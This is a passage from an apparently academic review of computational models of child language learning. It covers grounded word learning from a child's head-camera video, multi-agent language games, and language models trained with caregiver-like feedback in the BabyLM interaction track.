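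The model has one network for images and another for words, and both turn their input into positions in a shared space. During training, it gets a video frame and what someone said at that moment. The training procedure moves the two positions closer together and moves the frame away from things people said at other times. A frame with a ball will often come with *ball* somewhere in the sentence, so over thousands of examples the word ends up near pictures of balls. The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and checking which picture was closest to the word. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

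This is much better evidence that a model learned what a word means than predicting the word's sound is. The model had no built-in list of objects and only a small sample of one child's life. However, people had transcribed the speech, so the model never had to find *ball* in a stream of sound. It also received still frames, which suit nouns like *ball* better than verbs like *give*.

Matching words to what they name is hard because of how people talk. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say *gavagai* as a rabbit runs past and cannot be sure whether the word means the rabbit, a part of it or something else. Parents also name things that are not in view. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, point out that caregivers say little in head-camera video, and their words are only loosely timed to what the camera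 shows. The named object may be out of frame or hard to pick out among other things. The researchers built a model that first picks out objects and follows them from frame to frame, then links words to these objects instead of to the whole picture. On the test with Sam's videos, this raised accuracy by 2.6 points over the 2024 model. This small gain suggests that following objects solves only part of the problem.

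The test is also easier than real word use. A child who wants the ball has to choose *ball* from all the words it knows, and a listener has to find the ball in a whole room. In simulated scenes in *GAVAGAI* (2026), a model that had to choose among all 60 objects in its vocabulary scored below 25%. That is well above the 2% that guessing would give, but far below what a model that knew the words would score.

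Critics also doubted that such training resembles how children learn. Most models go over the data repeatedly and in random order, and Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that such differences undermine any conclusion about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that processes a child's video once, in the order of recording, and still learns which words go with which things. In the study by Raviv and colleagues, the first child's model performed very poorly after a single pass. The tasks differ in too many ways to be sure why the results differ, but a likely reason is that the video models start with transcribed words.

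The result also holds for the two children in the collection other than Sam. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe more of the recordings, which gave them seven times as much training data. They trained models on each child's recordings, and these models could also link words to pictures.

Other researchers have combined sound and sight without transcripts. Räsänen describes a 2016 model by David Harwath and others that learned from 111,400 photographs and recordings of people describing them. It had no list of words, yet the part that processes speech responded most strongly when the speaker named something in the picture, and it represented recordings of the same word similarly. Räsänen suggests that sight could help infants find words in speech. If a stretch of sound keeps coming up when a ball is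 in view, the infant could remember it as a unit, and so might not need a separate skill for cutting speech into words. However, the speakers in this experiment were describing the picture in front of them, whereas parents are more likely to say things like *careful* or *give it to grandma*.

### Watching without taking part

None of these models can affect the scenes they learn from. The model trained on Sam's recordings receives the same next frame regardless of what it has learned, and nobody in the recordings responds to it. The parent in the video waits for Sam, follows Sam's gaze and names what Sam is holding, while the model only receives the results. In this respect it resembles the yoked infants in the babbling experiments.

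The recordings are better training data than they would be if nobody had responded to the child. The camera moves with Sam's head, so the picture shows what Sam wanted to look at, and the parent's words partly depend on what Sam has just done. A model that learns *ball* from these recordings has benefited from Sam's interaction. Its success does not show that children could learn as well if nobody answered them, because then the recordings would contain different words and different views.

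The models do rule out the strong claim that every learner must take part in conversation to form speech-sound categories or link common nouns to objects. The text-free models in Räsänen's review form speech-sound categories from audiobooks, and the model trained on Sam's recordings links common nouns to objects from video. This agrees with the experiments on overhearing.

These results do not support any wider conclusion about interaction, because the tests cover only sounds, the shapes of words and a few dozen nouns. A picture can show what *ball* refers to, but *please*, *no* and *gimme* get their meaning from what a speaker is trying to achieve. A model with no desire for objects has no use for *gimme*, and none of these tests measures whether it has learned what the word does.

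Failures are equally weak evidence about interaction. The model trained on home recordings scored at chance, but it scored higher with clean audiobooks and still no partner, so noise probably caused the low score. Silva and colleagues gained their few points by processing the picture differently, also without a partner.

The recordings also cannot show how many words of input a response saves a learner, since no recorded parent ever answers the model. Researchers could run a more modest experiment with the existing recordings by separating the moments when a parent was answering the child from those when the parent was talking to someone else, then training one model on each, with equal amounts of speech and video. If the model trained on replies to the child learned more, those replies would be richer input even for a learner that only observes them, and the difference between the models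 would measure how much richer. The experiment still could not measure what a learner gains from having its own attempts answered, because that requires a learner that can act. Raviv and colleagues say their next step is a model that can act in its surroundings and learn from what happens.

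## Artificial agents that learn words and grammar through simulated exchanges

Since the 1990s, researchers have written programs, known as agents, that start without any words and learn them by exchanging messages about a scene rather than by predicting text. These agents act and get responses, although their surroundings are much simpler than a family home. Beuls and Van Eecke use two experiments with such agents to argue that machines that learn from exchanges acquire a different kind of linguistic knowledge than language models do.

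### Language games

The computer scientist Luc Steels began this research to study how languages emerge, since there is no record of the first ones. *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Steels, 1998) describes agents, including robots, that formed a shared vocabulary through local exchanges, without central control.

Each exchange is a language game, a minimal form of situated communicative interaction in which two agents follow a script to complete a task, such as singling out an object. According to *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020), both agents first perceive the scene through their own sensors. The speaker then puts a meaning into words, the hearer interprets them, the speaker gives feedback, and both agents update their stored knowledge. Neither can access the other's knowledge, so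 they can build a shared vocabulary only from the words they exchange and the feedback.

### Ten agents naming objects

*Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024) describes the naming experiment that Beuls and Van Eecke present in simplified form. The experiment uses ten agents and a large collection of computer-made images of geometric objects. Image-processing software turns each object into 20 numbers, such as its area, its width-to-height ratio and the strength of each colour, and the agents perceive only these numbers.

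A word in an agent's vocabulary has a form such as *walibu*, a concept, and a score between 0 and 1 that tracks how well the word has worked. For every sensor, the concept stores a typical value, a spread around that value, and a weight for how much the sensor matters. An exchange goes like this:

1. The program draws a scene of three to ten objects and picks two agents, a speaker and a listener.
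2. It chooses one object as the topic and reveals the choice only to the speaker.
3. The speaker finds the words in its vocabulary that fit the topic better than they fit any other object in the scene, and sends the best one. If it has none, it makes up a form and stores the topic's sensor values as the concept.
4. The listener points to the object that best fits its own concept for that form, or signals that it does not know the form.
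5. The speaker signals success, or signals failure and points to the topic.
6. Both agents adjust their scores and concepts. A listener that did not know the form adds it to its vocabulary.

The fit between a concept c and an object X is

sim(c, X) = Σᵢ (ωᵢ / Σⱼ ωⱼ) · exp(−|xᵢ − μᵢ| / σᵢ),

where xᵢ is the object's value on sensor i, and μᵢ, σᵢ and ωᵢ are the concept's typical value, spread and weight for that sensor. The exponential is 1 when the object has exactly the typical value and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1.

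Suppose there are only two sensors, area and redness. The speaker's concept for *walibu* has a typical area of 0.20, with a spread of 0.10 and a weight of 0.9, and a typical redness of 0.50, with a spread of 0.20 and a weight of 0.3. Area therefore counts for three quarters of the fit and redness for one quarter. The topic is a small ball.

| Object | Area | Redness | Fit on area | Fit on redness | Overall fit |
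|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (topic) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Cube | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Cylinder | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The cube's redness exactly matches the typical value, but the ball still fits better overall because area has more weight. The speaker then multiplies the word's score by the ball's lead over its closest competitor. If *walibu* is new, its score is 0.5, so it gets 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. Another word with a score of 0.8 but a lead of only 0.10 would get 0.08, so the speaker sends *walibu*.

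If the listener points to the ball, both agents raise their score for *walibu* by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. The rival loses up to 0.02, depending on how similar its concept is. In the same scene, *walibu* would now get 0.12 and have a larger lead over the rival. After a failure, *walibu* would instead lose 0.1.

The concept's typical values also move towards the ball's. The weight of area rises from 0.90 to 0.94 because area distinguished the ball from the other objects, while the weight of redness drops from 0.30 to 0.03 because redness matched the cube better than the ball. Weights fall much faster than they rise, so many words end up depending on only a few sensors.

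### A small vocabulary that works

After a million exchanges, Botoko Ekila and colleagues stopped all learning and tested the agents on scenes with objects they had never encountered. The listener found the topic in 99.65% of exchanges, compared with roughly one in six if it had pointed at random. Each agent used about 47 words. In 94% of cases the listener would have chosen the same word if it had been the speaker, and the few remaining differences in usage did not hinder communication.

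Vocabularies grew quickly at first, to about 90 words per agent after 50,000 exchanges, because agents kept inventing words for objects that others had already named. The scores then eliminated duplicates. The method also worked on descriptions of wine samples and credit card transactions, with success above 99.5% and just over 50 words per agent.

The agents built categories that suited their sensors and task, and their words do not match English ones. One agent used *demoxu* mostly for small spheres, but its concept was an object that covers about 1% of the image and fills most of the box around it. In the wine world, *zapose* meant a sugar content of about 12 grams per litre.

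Agents could also communicate when their senses differed. When each agent had a random half of the 20 sensors, they succeeded 86% of the time, although the listener would have chosen the same word only 59% of the time. This distantly resembles how blind and sighted people use the same words for animals. Heavy random noise in the sensor readings had a similar effect, with 87% success and 47% agreement on words.

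Pointing works perfectly in this experiment, though, because the program marks the topic directly in the listener's sensor readings. The listener still has to learn which properties a word covers, but unlike a child in a cluttered room, it never has to work out which object a gesture or remark is about.

### Photographs and the value of switching roles

The same research group has since replaced the hand-designed concepts with neural networks. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained ten agents to pick out colours or photographs, including faces and everyday scenes. Their success rate ranged from 96.5% to 99.6%. With 1,000 agents, it was about 96% on one set of photographs.

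This study comes closest to isolating what an exchange contributes. In one version, half of the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. On photographs of faces, they succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 97% when agents switched roles. But the chance that two agents used the same symbol for the same scene fell from 83% to 14%. The listeners had learned a separate vocabulary for every speaker. Feedback was therefore enough for the agents to understand each other, but a common language depended on agents reusing, as speakers, what they had learned as listeners.

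Newcomers also learned a language faster when its speakers agreed more on the words. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new agent to populations that had agreed on colour words to different degrees. The new agent needed about 10,000 exchanges to reach 95% success where agreement was lowest and fewer than 5,000 where it was highest. That is still a lot of practice for a handful of colour words, since toddlers in laboratory studies learn the name of a new toy in one session.

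The agents' vocabulary stays as small as the game allows. When each scene contained only two pictures, about four symbols made up 95% of everything the agents said. They succeeded 99.6% of the time, and nothing in the task rewarded a richer language. When the pictures were faces, one common symbol went with a mixture of smiling, young and blond-haired people. That was good enough to tell ten faces apart, but it is not a concept most people would name.

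### Learning to answer English questions

Learning single words does not involve grammar, so Nevens, Doumen and colleagues (2022), in *Language Acquisition through Intention Reading and Pattern Finding*, had a tutor agent that knew English question forms talk to a learner agent that knew none. Both agents could ask and answer questions about scenes of geometric objects.

Suppose the tutor asks *How many blocks are there?* The learner cannot answer, so the tutor gives the answer, 4. The learner then searches for a chain of simple operations that produces 4 in this scene, such as taking the scene, keeping the cubes and counting them. It stores the whole question with that chain.

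Later the tutor asks *How many spheres are there?*, and the answer is 3. The learner finds a chain that keeps the balls and counts them. Because the two questions differ in one word and the two chains in one step, the learner infers that *block* refers to cubes, *sphere* refers to balls, and *How many Xs are there?* means counting whatever X names. The procedure is the same as in the *bear gone* example, except that the software searches through possible programs instead of reading intentions.

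What the learner already knows narrows the search. Once it has *red* and *block*, it can interpret part of *What is the red block made of?* and needs to find only the remaining operations. It then stores a pattern with two open slots, *What is the X Y made of?*

The search often goes wrong at first. If a scene has four cubes and four metal objects, the agent can answer the question about blocks correctly by counting the metal objects. It corrects such mistakes by scoring its constructions. A new construction starts at 0.5 and loses 0.4 each time it leads to a failure, so two failures in a row remove it. A success adds 0.1, and constructions that could have been used instead lose 0.1.

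In ten runs of the experiment, the learner's success rate was above 78% after 5,000 exchanges, above 98% after 10,000, and at least 99.9% from 25,000 onwards. It reached a stable 100% only after 200,000 exchanges, because some wrong meanings give the right answer in nearly every scene. The number of stored constructions peaked at 1,048, then fell to 149 as general patterns replaced specific ones.

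The learner applied its patterns to new questions as well as memorising answers. There were 10,044 different questions, so if they came up at random, over a third had not yet occurred after 10,000 exchanges. The learner could hardly have succeeded 98% of the time by memorisation alone.

### What the researchers built in

These results depend on a lot of help that a child does not get.

| Part of the task | What the learner received | What a child has to do |
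|---|---|---|
| Scene | A list of objects with their size, colour, material and shape | Find the objects in a changing view |
| Concepts | All the colours, shapes, sizes and materials | Learn which distinctions the language makes |
| Reasoning | Six ready-made operations, such as filtering and counting | Develop these abilities |
| Speech | Typed questions, compared word by word | Find the words in running speech |
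| Feedback | The correct answer after every failure | Manage with occasional and unclear reactions |
| Partner's purpose | Always a question about the scene | Work out whether a remark is a request, a joke or a warning |

The most important item is the set of operations, which Nevens and colleagues based on annotations that came with the questions. They left out questions about comparisons, spatial relations and combinations such as *either spheres or cylinders*, arguing that such questions are unlike anything a young child hears. But leaving them out also meant that the learner's six operations were enough to express every remaining question, so the learner had to find the right chain of operations but never had to discover that it lacked one.

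Beuls and Van Eecke assume that the learner already acquired its concepts in something like the naming experiment. That experiment produced invented words such as *demoxu* rather than English words such as *sphere*, so the two experiments do not fit together directly. In a separate experiment by the group, however, an agent learned existing concepts, which makes the assumption more reasonable.

Some of the built-in knowledge is defensible, since toddlers also bring perception and reasoning to language, and a model of grammar learning need not also model vision. The experiment shows that a learner with suitable abilities can work out the meanings of sentences, and the grammar behind them, from scenes and answers alone. It provides little evidence about how learners acquire those abilities, and "starting without linguistic knowledge" still allows a learner to start with a lot of other knowledge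 and skills.

### Whether the knowledge differs in kind

Beuls and Van Eecke have a good case that their agents store something a text-trained model does not. The agent's construction for *How many Xs are there?* is a procedure it can run on a scene. The agent can use it to interpret a question or to ask one, and a researcher can read it. A text-trained model has parameters that make *four* likely after certain words, and researchers have to investigate whether anything in those parameters corresponds to counting.

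However, they attribute this difference to situated communicative interaction, which the experiments do not establish. Much of the difference comes from the experiments' design. An agent programmed to store a form with a concept will do so whether it takes part in an exchange or only observes it. A listener in the naming experiment needs the word, the scene and the object the speaker meant, and an observer given all three could make almost the same adjustments. In the question experiment, the tutor's answer does not depend on what the learner replied, so a file of scenes, questions and answers would teach most of the same grammar. The main exception is when the learner asks its own questions, because it then tries new combinations of words and patterns and keeps only those that succeed.

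Neither experiment includes such an observer, which would be the equivalent of a yoked control. The model trained on Sam's head-camera recordings also suggests that grounding contributes more to learning than exchange does, because it linked words to pictures without taking part in any exchanges. The neural agents of Toquebiau and colleagues compare words and images in a shared space, much as that model does, so they differ from a language model in linking words to images, not in having a readable set of constructions.

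Beuls and Van Eecke also claim that their agents avoid the made-up facts that language models produce, because the agents' utterances depend on the scene and a communicative task, not only on which words tend to occur together. That is true, but the question-answering learner gets a complete and correct list of everything in the scene. It can still answer wrongly when it has the wrong meaning for a word, and the naming agents failed in 13% of exchanges when their sensors were very noisy. A system that had to talk about things it could not perceive, as people often do, would not have this protection.

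The claim about data is also untested. If an average question has seven words, 25,000 exchanges contain about 175,000 words, which an average child hears in less than ten days. But the learner acquired only about 33 words and short phrases, with a narrow range of questions. Nevens and colleagues describe their method as more data-efficient than neural networks that answer questions about images. Many of those networks start from images without supplied concepts or operations, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of exchanges from the benefit of having concepts and operations supplied.

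### From games to open conversation

Beuls and Van Eecke say the experiments were never meant as a practical alternative to large language models, and they do not expect agent simulations to match those models' results in the near future. They claim that better simulations of how people learn offer a promising route. *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024), a review from the same research group, calls intention reading in real-world situations "probably too ambitious for the short term" and suggests virtual reality as a possible setting. It adds that current representations of meaning leave out prosody and posture.

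Success in a game is also poor evidence about conversation, because the game fixes what each partner is trying to do. In the naming experiment, the speaker always wants the listener to find one object. In the example of the locked laboratory door, the hard part is working out why a colleague mentioned it. Beuls and Van Eecke argue that learning with a communicative purpose will eventually be necessary for such inferences. They may be right, but no agent in these experiments had to make one.

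The agents that infer meanings do so in a tiny artificial world, and extending the method to natural speech has so far meant supplying the meanings instead. Doumen, Beuls and Van Eecke (2024), in *Modelling constructivist language acquisition through syntactico-semantic pattern finding*, studied grammar learning with a learner that was given the meaning of each question. *Cross-linguistically consistent semantic and syntactic annotation of child-directed speech* describes a model that learns from real speech to children, but it too is given a representation of each utterance's meaning.

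The thesis *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots* studies how humanoid robots develop a shared vocabulary, and its central problem is how a robot can guess what an unknown word means. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* reports that even naming individual objects required more robust models once researchers moved from simulation to physical robots. The neural agents are a step towards realistic input, but they send one symbol at a time from a fixed set of 100 and cannot yet combine symbols into sentences.

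Agents that communicate only with each other may also develop codes that people cannot follow. Kouwenhoven, Verhoef and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine*, point out that such codes often lack core properties of human language. When agents start from a pretrained language model and talk only to each other, their language drifts until it causes misunderstandings. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose that people join the games regularly, as visitors did at a public exhibition of Steels's Talking Heads experiment, where both humans and agents could suggest words.

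People would then have to supply the replies. At ten seconds each, the 25,000 exchanges in the question experiment would take one tutor about 70 hours. That is feasible for 33 words and a few question types, but the time needed for a whole language is unknown, because nobody has measured how the number of exchanges grows with vocabulary and grammar.

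## Language models trained with caregiver-like feedback

Few people would take part in 25,000 exchanges with a computer program, so some researchers use the many replies from parents to children in CHILDES. They train one model to predict such replies and use its predictions to teach another. Whether parents' replies teach children grammar is an old question. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents rarely correct their children's grammar, so if children learn grammar from replies at all, they must learn it mostly from everyday ones such as *hm?* and *yes, it is*.

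### Learning grammar with little correction

Negative evidence is information that a sentence is not possible in a language. A child may say *goed* as well as *went*, for example, while the parents say only *went*. The child's grammar also allows *went*, so nothing the parents say contradicts it. If nobody corrects *goed*, it is unclear why the child ever stops saying it. Some theorists concluded that children must be born with constraints that rule out most such errors, while others concluded that parents' replies contain more information about grammar than open correction does.

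Language models suggest that a learner can rule out errors without being corrected. When *went* keeps appearing in pretraining text where *goed* could have, the model comes to give *goed* a very low probability. The small models trained only on adults' speech to children learned their grammar this way, but replies to a learner's own utterances might still teach it something more.

Fourtassi (2026), in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, gives the example of a child who says *Need some milk*, hears *Hm?* and tries again with *I need some milk*. *Hm?* is a clarification request, and its opposite is an acknowledgment such as *okay*. A parent can also reply with a recast, which repeats the child's meaning in correct form, such as *yes, he is a lion* in reply to *he a lion*, or reuse the child's sentence frame with different words, answering *I like ducks* with *I like horses*. The parent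 need not be thinking about grammar when giving any of these replies.

Mitja Nikolaus, Laurent Prévot and Fourtassi looked for a link between caregivers' replies and children's grammar in a large collection of transcripts. According to *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, caregivers were more likely to acknowledge grammatical utterances and more likely to ask for clarification of ungrammatical ones. Children's next utterances were also more grammatical after a negative signal, such as a clarification request.

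A single reply, however, is weak evidence of whether an utterance was grammatical. Suppose, hypothetically, that a parent says *what?* after 20% of ungrammatical utterances and 10% of grammatical ones, and that half of the child's utterances are grammatical. Hearing *what?* then raises the chance that the utterance was ungrammatical from 50% to 67%, and any other reply lowers it to 47%. The child would need many replies to the same kind of sentence to be confident.

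The child also has to work out which part of the utterance the reply concerns, a problem researchers call credit assignment. A caregiver who answers *need some milk* with *Hm?* may be reacting to the missing *I*, a mumbled word, a noisy kettle, or the fact that the child has just had milk. Parents' habits may narrow this down a little. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which missing subjects drew more reactions from caregivers than some other errors did.

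Transcripts cannot easily show whether any of these replies causes learning, because every child gets all of them at once. Withholding one kind from a child for years would be unethical, but researchers can train a language model without it.

### Turning replies into rewards

Nikolaus and Fourtassi adapted the training that companies use to fit chatbots to human judgements. They pretrained a model on child-directed speech, then rewarded it for producing utterances that a caregiver would probably not query. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* reports that the model's utterances became more grammatical but its scores on grammar benchmarks did not improve.

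That experiment covered only clarification requests. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, compared several kinds of reply. They pretrained small GPT-2-style models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of what caregivers say in CHILDES, leaving out the children's speech. Then they used software to score each caregiver's reply to a child in four ways:

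- communicative feedback: whether the reply was an acknowledgment or a clarification request
- structural alignment: how far the reply reused the child's sentence structure
- semantic contingency: how close the reply was in meaning to what the child had said
- affective feedback: how warm and approving the reply was

The structural score compares pairs of neighbouring word classes. If B(c) is the set of pairs in the child's utterance and B(a) the set in the adult's reply, the score is

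|B(c) ∩ B(a)| / max(|B(c)|, |B(a)|).

For example, *the dog is running* has the pairs article–noun, noun–auxiliary and auxiliary–verb. The reply *yes, the dog is running* has those three pairs plus one for *yes the*, so it scores 3/4. If the child had said only *dog running*, whose only pair is noun–verb, the same reply would score 0.

For each kind of feedback, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model that takes a child's utterance and predicts the score of the reply. The pretrained language model then produced utterances of its own, starting from one or two words of caregiver speech, and the reward model scored them. If the scores average 0.4, an utterance with 0.7 becomes more probable and one with 0.1 less so. In simplified form, the training maximises

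E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for an utterance x, π is the language model as it now is and π₀ is the model after pretraining. KL measures how far their probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the penalty for moving. Without such a penalty, the model could drift into strings that score well but are no longer English.

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiments with three random seeds each for pretraining, reinforcement and the generation of test utterances. They also trained one model with an idealised reward for grammatical sentences, to test whether the procedure could teach grammar at all.

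### Which replies helped

Each finished model produced up to 10,000 utterances at a time, which a classifier marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. According to Fourtassi, three people labelled utterances from 20 transcripts of children aged two to five, and researchers built the classifier by training a language model on these labels. The table gives the estimated change in the probability of a grammatical utterance, compared with the same model before reinforcement. The estimates adjust for utterance length and the share of non-words.

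| Reply that earned the reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the child's structure | +0.077 | +0.060 |
| No clarification request | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgment | +0.017 (not significant) | +0.017 (not significant) |
| Warmth | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | −0.092 | −0.061 |

The largest gain was about eight more grammatical utterances per hundred. Grammar-correction software gave broadly the same pattern as the classifier. Models pretrained on only 100,000 words produced so many non-words, and varied so much between runs, that the effects were unreliable.

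The negative results act as a control. All the models went through the same procedure, but some became less grammatical, so reinforcement alone cannot explain the gains. The gains depended on which replies earned the reward.

Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they did not test. Competent speakers reuse well-formed sentences more than malformed ones, so a reward for reuse favours well-formed sentences even though no parent is trying to teach. A reward for similar meaning instead encourages the error in *dog running*. The recast *Yes, the dog is running* scores 0 for structure but high for meaning, because the two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

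The rewards that made grammar worse may have improved other aspects of the models' language. Models rewarded for warmth produced longer utterances, and those rewarded for closeness of meaning used more content words and a more varied vocabulary than the others. Liu and colleagues connect the longer utterances with the studies in which well-timed responses changed infants' babbling. In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022) likewise give feedback a role in helping children speak intelligibly, which comes before grammar.

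Some of the improvement may come from the model avoiding errors by keeping to a few easy sentence frames. The examples that Liu and colleagues give for the structure reward include *he is a turtle*, *i am a monkey* and *so that is a duck*, while the model without feedback produced *you want to look at some more pictures?* Controlling for sentence length does not fully rule out this explanation, because some five-word sentences are harder than others. Liu and colleagues reply that a model that unlearns errors is bound to become less varied, and they note that the model with the idealised reward was the least varied and also improved most on minimal pairs. But its reward model was trained on sentences from the minimal-pair benchmarks themselves, BLiMP and Zorro, so its gains there are unsurprising.

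The reward models also had advantages that no child has. They all started from a model that Microsoft had pretrained on a large amount of written text, and they learned from replies to many children. They could then score up to about six million of a language model's utterances. A child whose parents answered a thousand utterances a day would need almost 17 years to get that many replies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary replies contain information about grammar, but weaker evidence that a child could extract it.

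### Rewards for being understood

Some researchers reward language models for communicating successfully rather than for producing grammatical sentences, much as a child who asks for milk is rewarded by getting it. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* describes an experiment by Stöpler and colleagues (2025) in which one language model summarises a passage and another answers a question from the summary alone. The first model is rewarded if the answer is right. The training changed how the model wrote its summaries but did not improve its scores on language tests.

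This is less surprising than it sounds, because listeners can often understand ungrammatical speech. *Storm, bridge closed* is enough to explain why a bridge was closed, and a child who says *need some milk* usually gets it. If children's grammar were shaped only by the need to be understood, they would have little reason to add the *I*.

*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* also reports a new experiment, in which the researchers trained a model on 10 million words of conversation from CHILDES, in groups of three turns. They then tested whether it gave a child's real reply a higher probability than a random child's utterance of the same length. It chose correctly in 64.3% of pairs, compared with 58.1% for a model the BabyLM organisers had trained on a more varied mixture. Training the CHILDES model directly to prefer real replies raised its score to 68.4% on 8,000 new pairs.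 When a large language model wrote the preferred replies instead, the score rose only to 64.9%, an increase that could be chance. Real conversation between children and parents apparently has patterns that imitations lack.

Reinforcement did not help. The researchers tried four rewards, all based on other language models:

- how many words the reply shared with one that a larger model had written in the role of a child
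- how close the two replies were in meaning
- a rating from 0 to 5 for fluency and fit
- how probable the larger model found the reply

After this training, the models chose the real reply in 60.6% to 63.7% of pairs, slightly less often than before. The rewards were also unstable, and the one based on ratings began to fall after about 3,000 steps. Comparing a reply with a single reference answer is a crude test, because a child who is asked where the kitty is can sensibly say *all gone*, *there* or *I want kitty*. None of these rewards were based on how real parents respond, which may be why they helped the models less than the rewards in Liu and colleagues' study, though the two teams also measured different things.

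None of the training on replies or rewards improved grammar scores. BLiMP scores stayed at 55% to 56%, far below the 72% of the organisers' model. But that model had learned from up to ten times as many words, including encyclopedia articles and stories, so the comparison is weak evidence about conversation as training text.

### A larger model as the teacher

A language model acting as the caregiver can cheaply give a learner millions of responses. *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (ter Hoeve, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research programme for such teachers and students. Its first experiments used tiny artificial languages. A teacher chose 10 of 100 sentences for its students to train on, and the students' average exam score served as feedback on its choice. In the first task, the teacher learned to pick sentences that used the exam's vocabulary. The students got no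 feedback on what they produced, so the teacher was learning to choose training material rather than to hold a conversation.

Later work gives the student model feedback on its own output. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* summarises an experiment by Ziqiao Ma and colleagues, who had a GPT-2 student continue pieces of text. They compared its continuations with those of a teacher model that had trained for longer, and rewarded the student for writing like a more experienced model. They alternated this with ordinary next-word training. Judging by its surprisal at test words, the student learned words better than a model given only ordinary training. Liu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that interaction can reduce the data a learner needs. The experiment is among the few direct tests of that idea, but the student also got the teacher's demonstrations, so some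 of the gain may come from good examples rather than from feedback on its own attempts.

Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, claim the largest saving in training data. Their student, also a GPT-2 model, continued the opening of a fairy tale. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama rated each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity, and the reward combined these scores with a bonus for length. A student trained on 90 million words that then told 331,200 stories got higher ratings than one trained on 500 million words that told none. The researchers conclude that a million words of interaction helped as much as 410 million words of pretraining.

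This ratio is a misleading estimate of what interaction saves a learner. The million words seem to be the teacher's scores, three for each of 331,200 stories, or about a million numbers. That count leaves out the student's own stories, which could run to 100 tokens each, or up to 33 million in all, and the vast amount of text from which the teacher learned what makes a good story. Success was also measured by the teacher's ratings, which the student had been trained to raise. The feedback made no difference on most of the BabyLM tests. The exception was keeping track of where objects are in a story, on which the most heavily pretrained model rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, a plausible side effect of learning to tell coherent stories.

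The feedback barely helped a student that had trained on only 20 million words. Its stories became longer, but the teacher still rated them close to zero. A reward can only strengthen something the learner already does occasionally, so it has nothing to strengthen in a model that never tells a coherent story. The same probably applies to the models Liu and colleagues pretrained on 100,000 words.

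Salhan and colleagues used a Llama model as a teacher to improve the conversation of a student model trained on 100 million words. When asked what it liked to do in summer, the student had replied *What's the matter?* and then *Nothing.* The Llama model rewrote such replies, and the researchers trained the student to prefer the rewritten versions. People then rated only ten of the student's dialogues. Most were grammatical and held together on the surface, but none was concise, appropriate or coherent.

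In this study, BLiMP scores did differ, from 70% for the basic model to about 75% for two of the student models that received feedback. But students trained on longer passages scored only about 56% with the same feedback, so passage length may explain the difference. Letting a teacher adjust its language to a set level of difficulty, as a parent might, brought little further benefit.

### BabyLM's interaction track

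In 2025 the BabyLM organisers added a track for this kind of training. Charpentier and colleagues explain that a student model could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and produce at most 100 million of its own. The teacher could send scores, comments or new text, but entrants could not give the student access to the teacher's internal states or word probabilities.

The organisers also built a baseline model for entrants to beat. The model completed unfinished passages, and the same version of Llama corrected its completions. The organisers trained the model on the corrected text and trained it to prefer the corrections to its own completions. Four participants submitted ten models, and the fairy-tale model by Mayer Martins and colleagues won.

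| GPT-2 model | Language tasks | Resemblance to people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Organisers' model with a correcting teacher | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winner, with a teacher rating its stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

All three models have the same basic design, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Training with teachers raised the overall score by about one point, with slightly lower scores on language tasks and slightly higher ones on resemblance. Random starting values can change scores by more than one point. GPT-BERT, which had no teacher, reached 43.5 overall, so a better design helped far more than interaction did. The organisers judge that interaction is not yet as effective as pretraining on natural text.

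### Better grammar or safer sentences

When feedback changes what a model produces but not its scores on BLiMP or Zorro, the model may have learned nothing new about grammar. It could just be producing fewer of the kinds of sentences it gets wrong. Similarly, a person who is unsure when to use *whom* can make fewer mistakes by avoiding the word, without learning the rule. Researchers also debate whether children who say something correctly know a rule or have learned a phrase.

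Liu and colleagues take the lack of improvement on these tests seriously because the tests use sentences unlike those the reward covered. They add that it is too early to conclude that the models learned nothing general. Reinforcement changes the probabilities of sentences that a model generates, and a toy model that mostly generates *he is a turtle* will almost never generate anything like a BLiMP sentence. Feedback therefore gives it hardly any direct training on the constructions in BLiMP.

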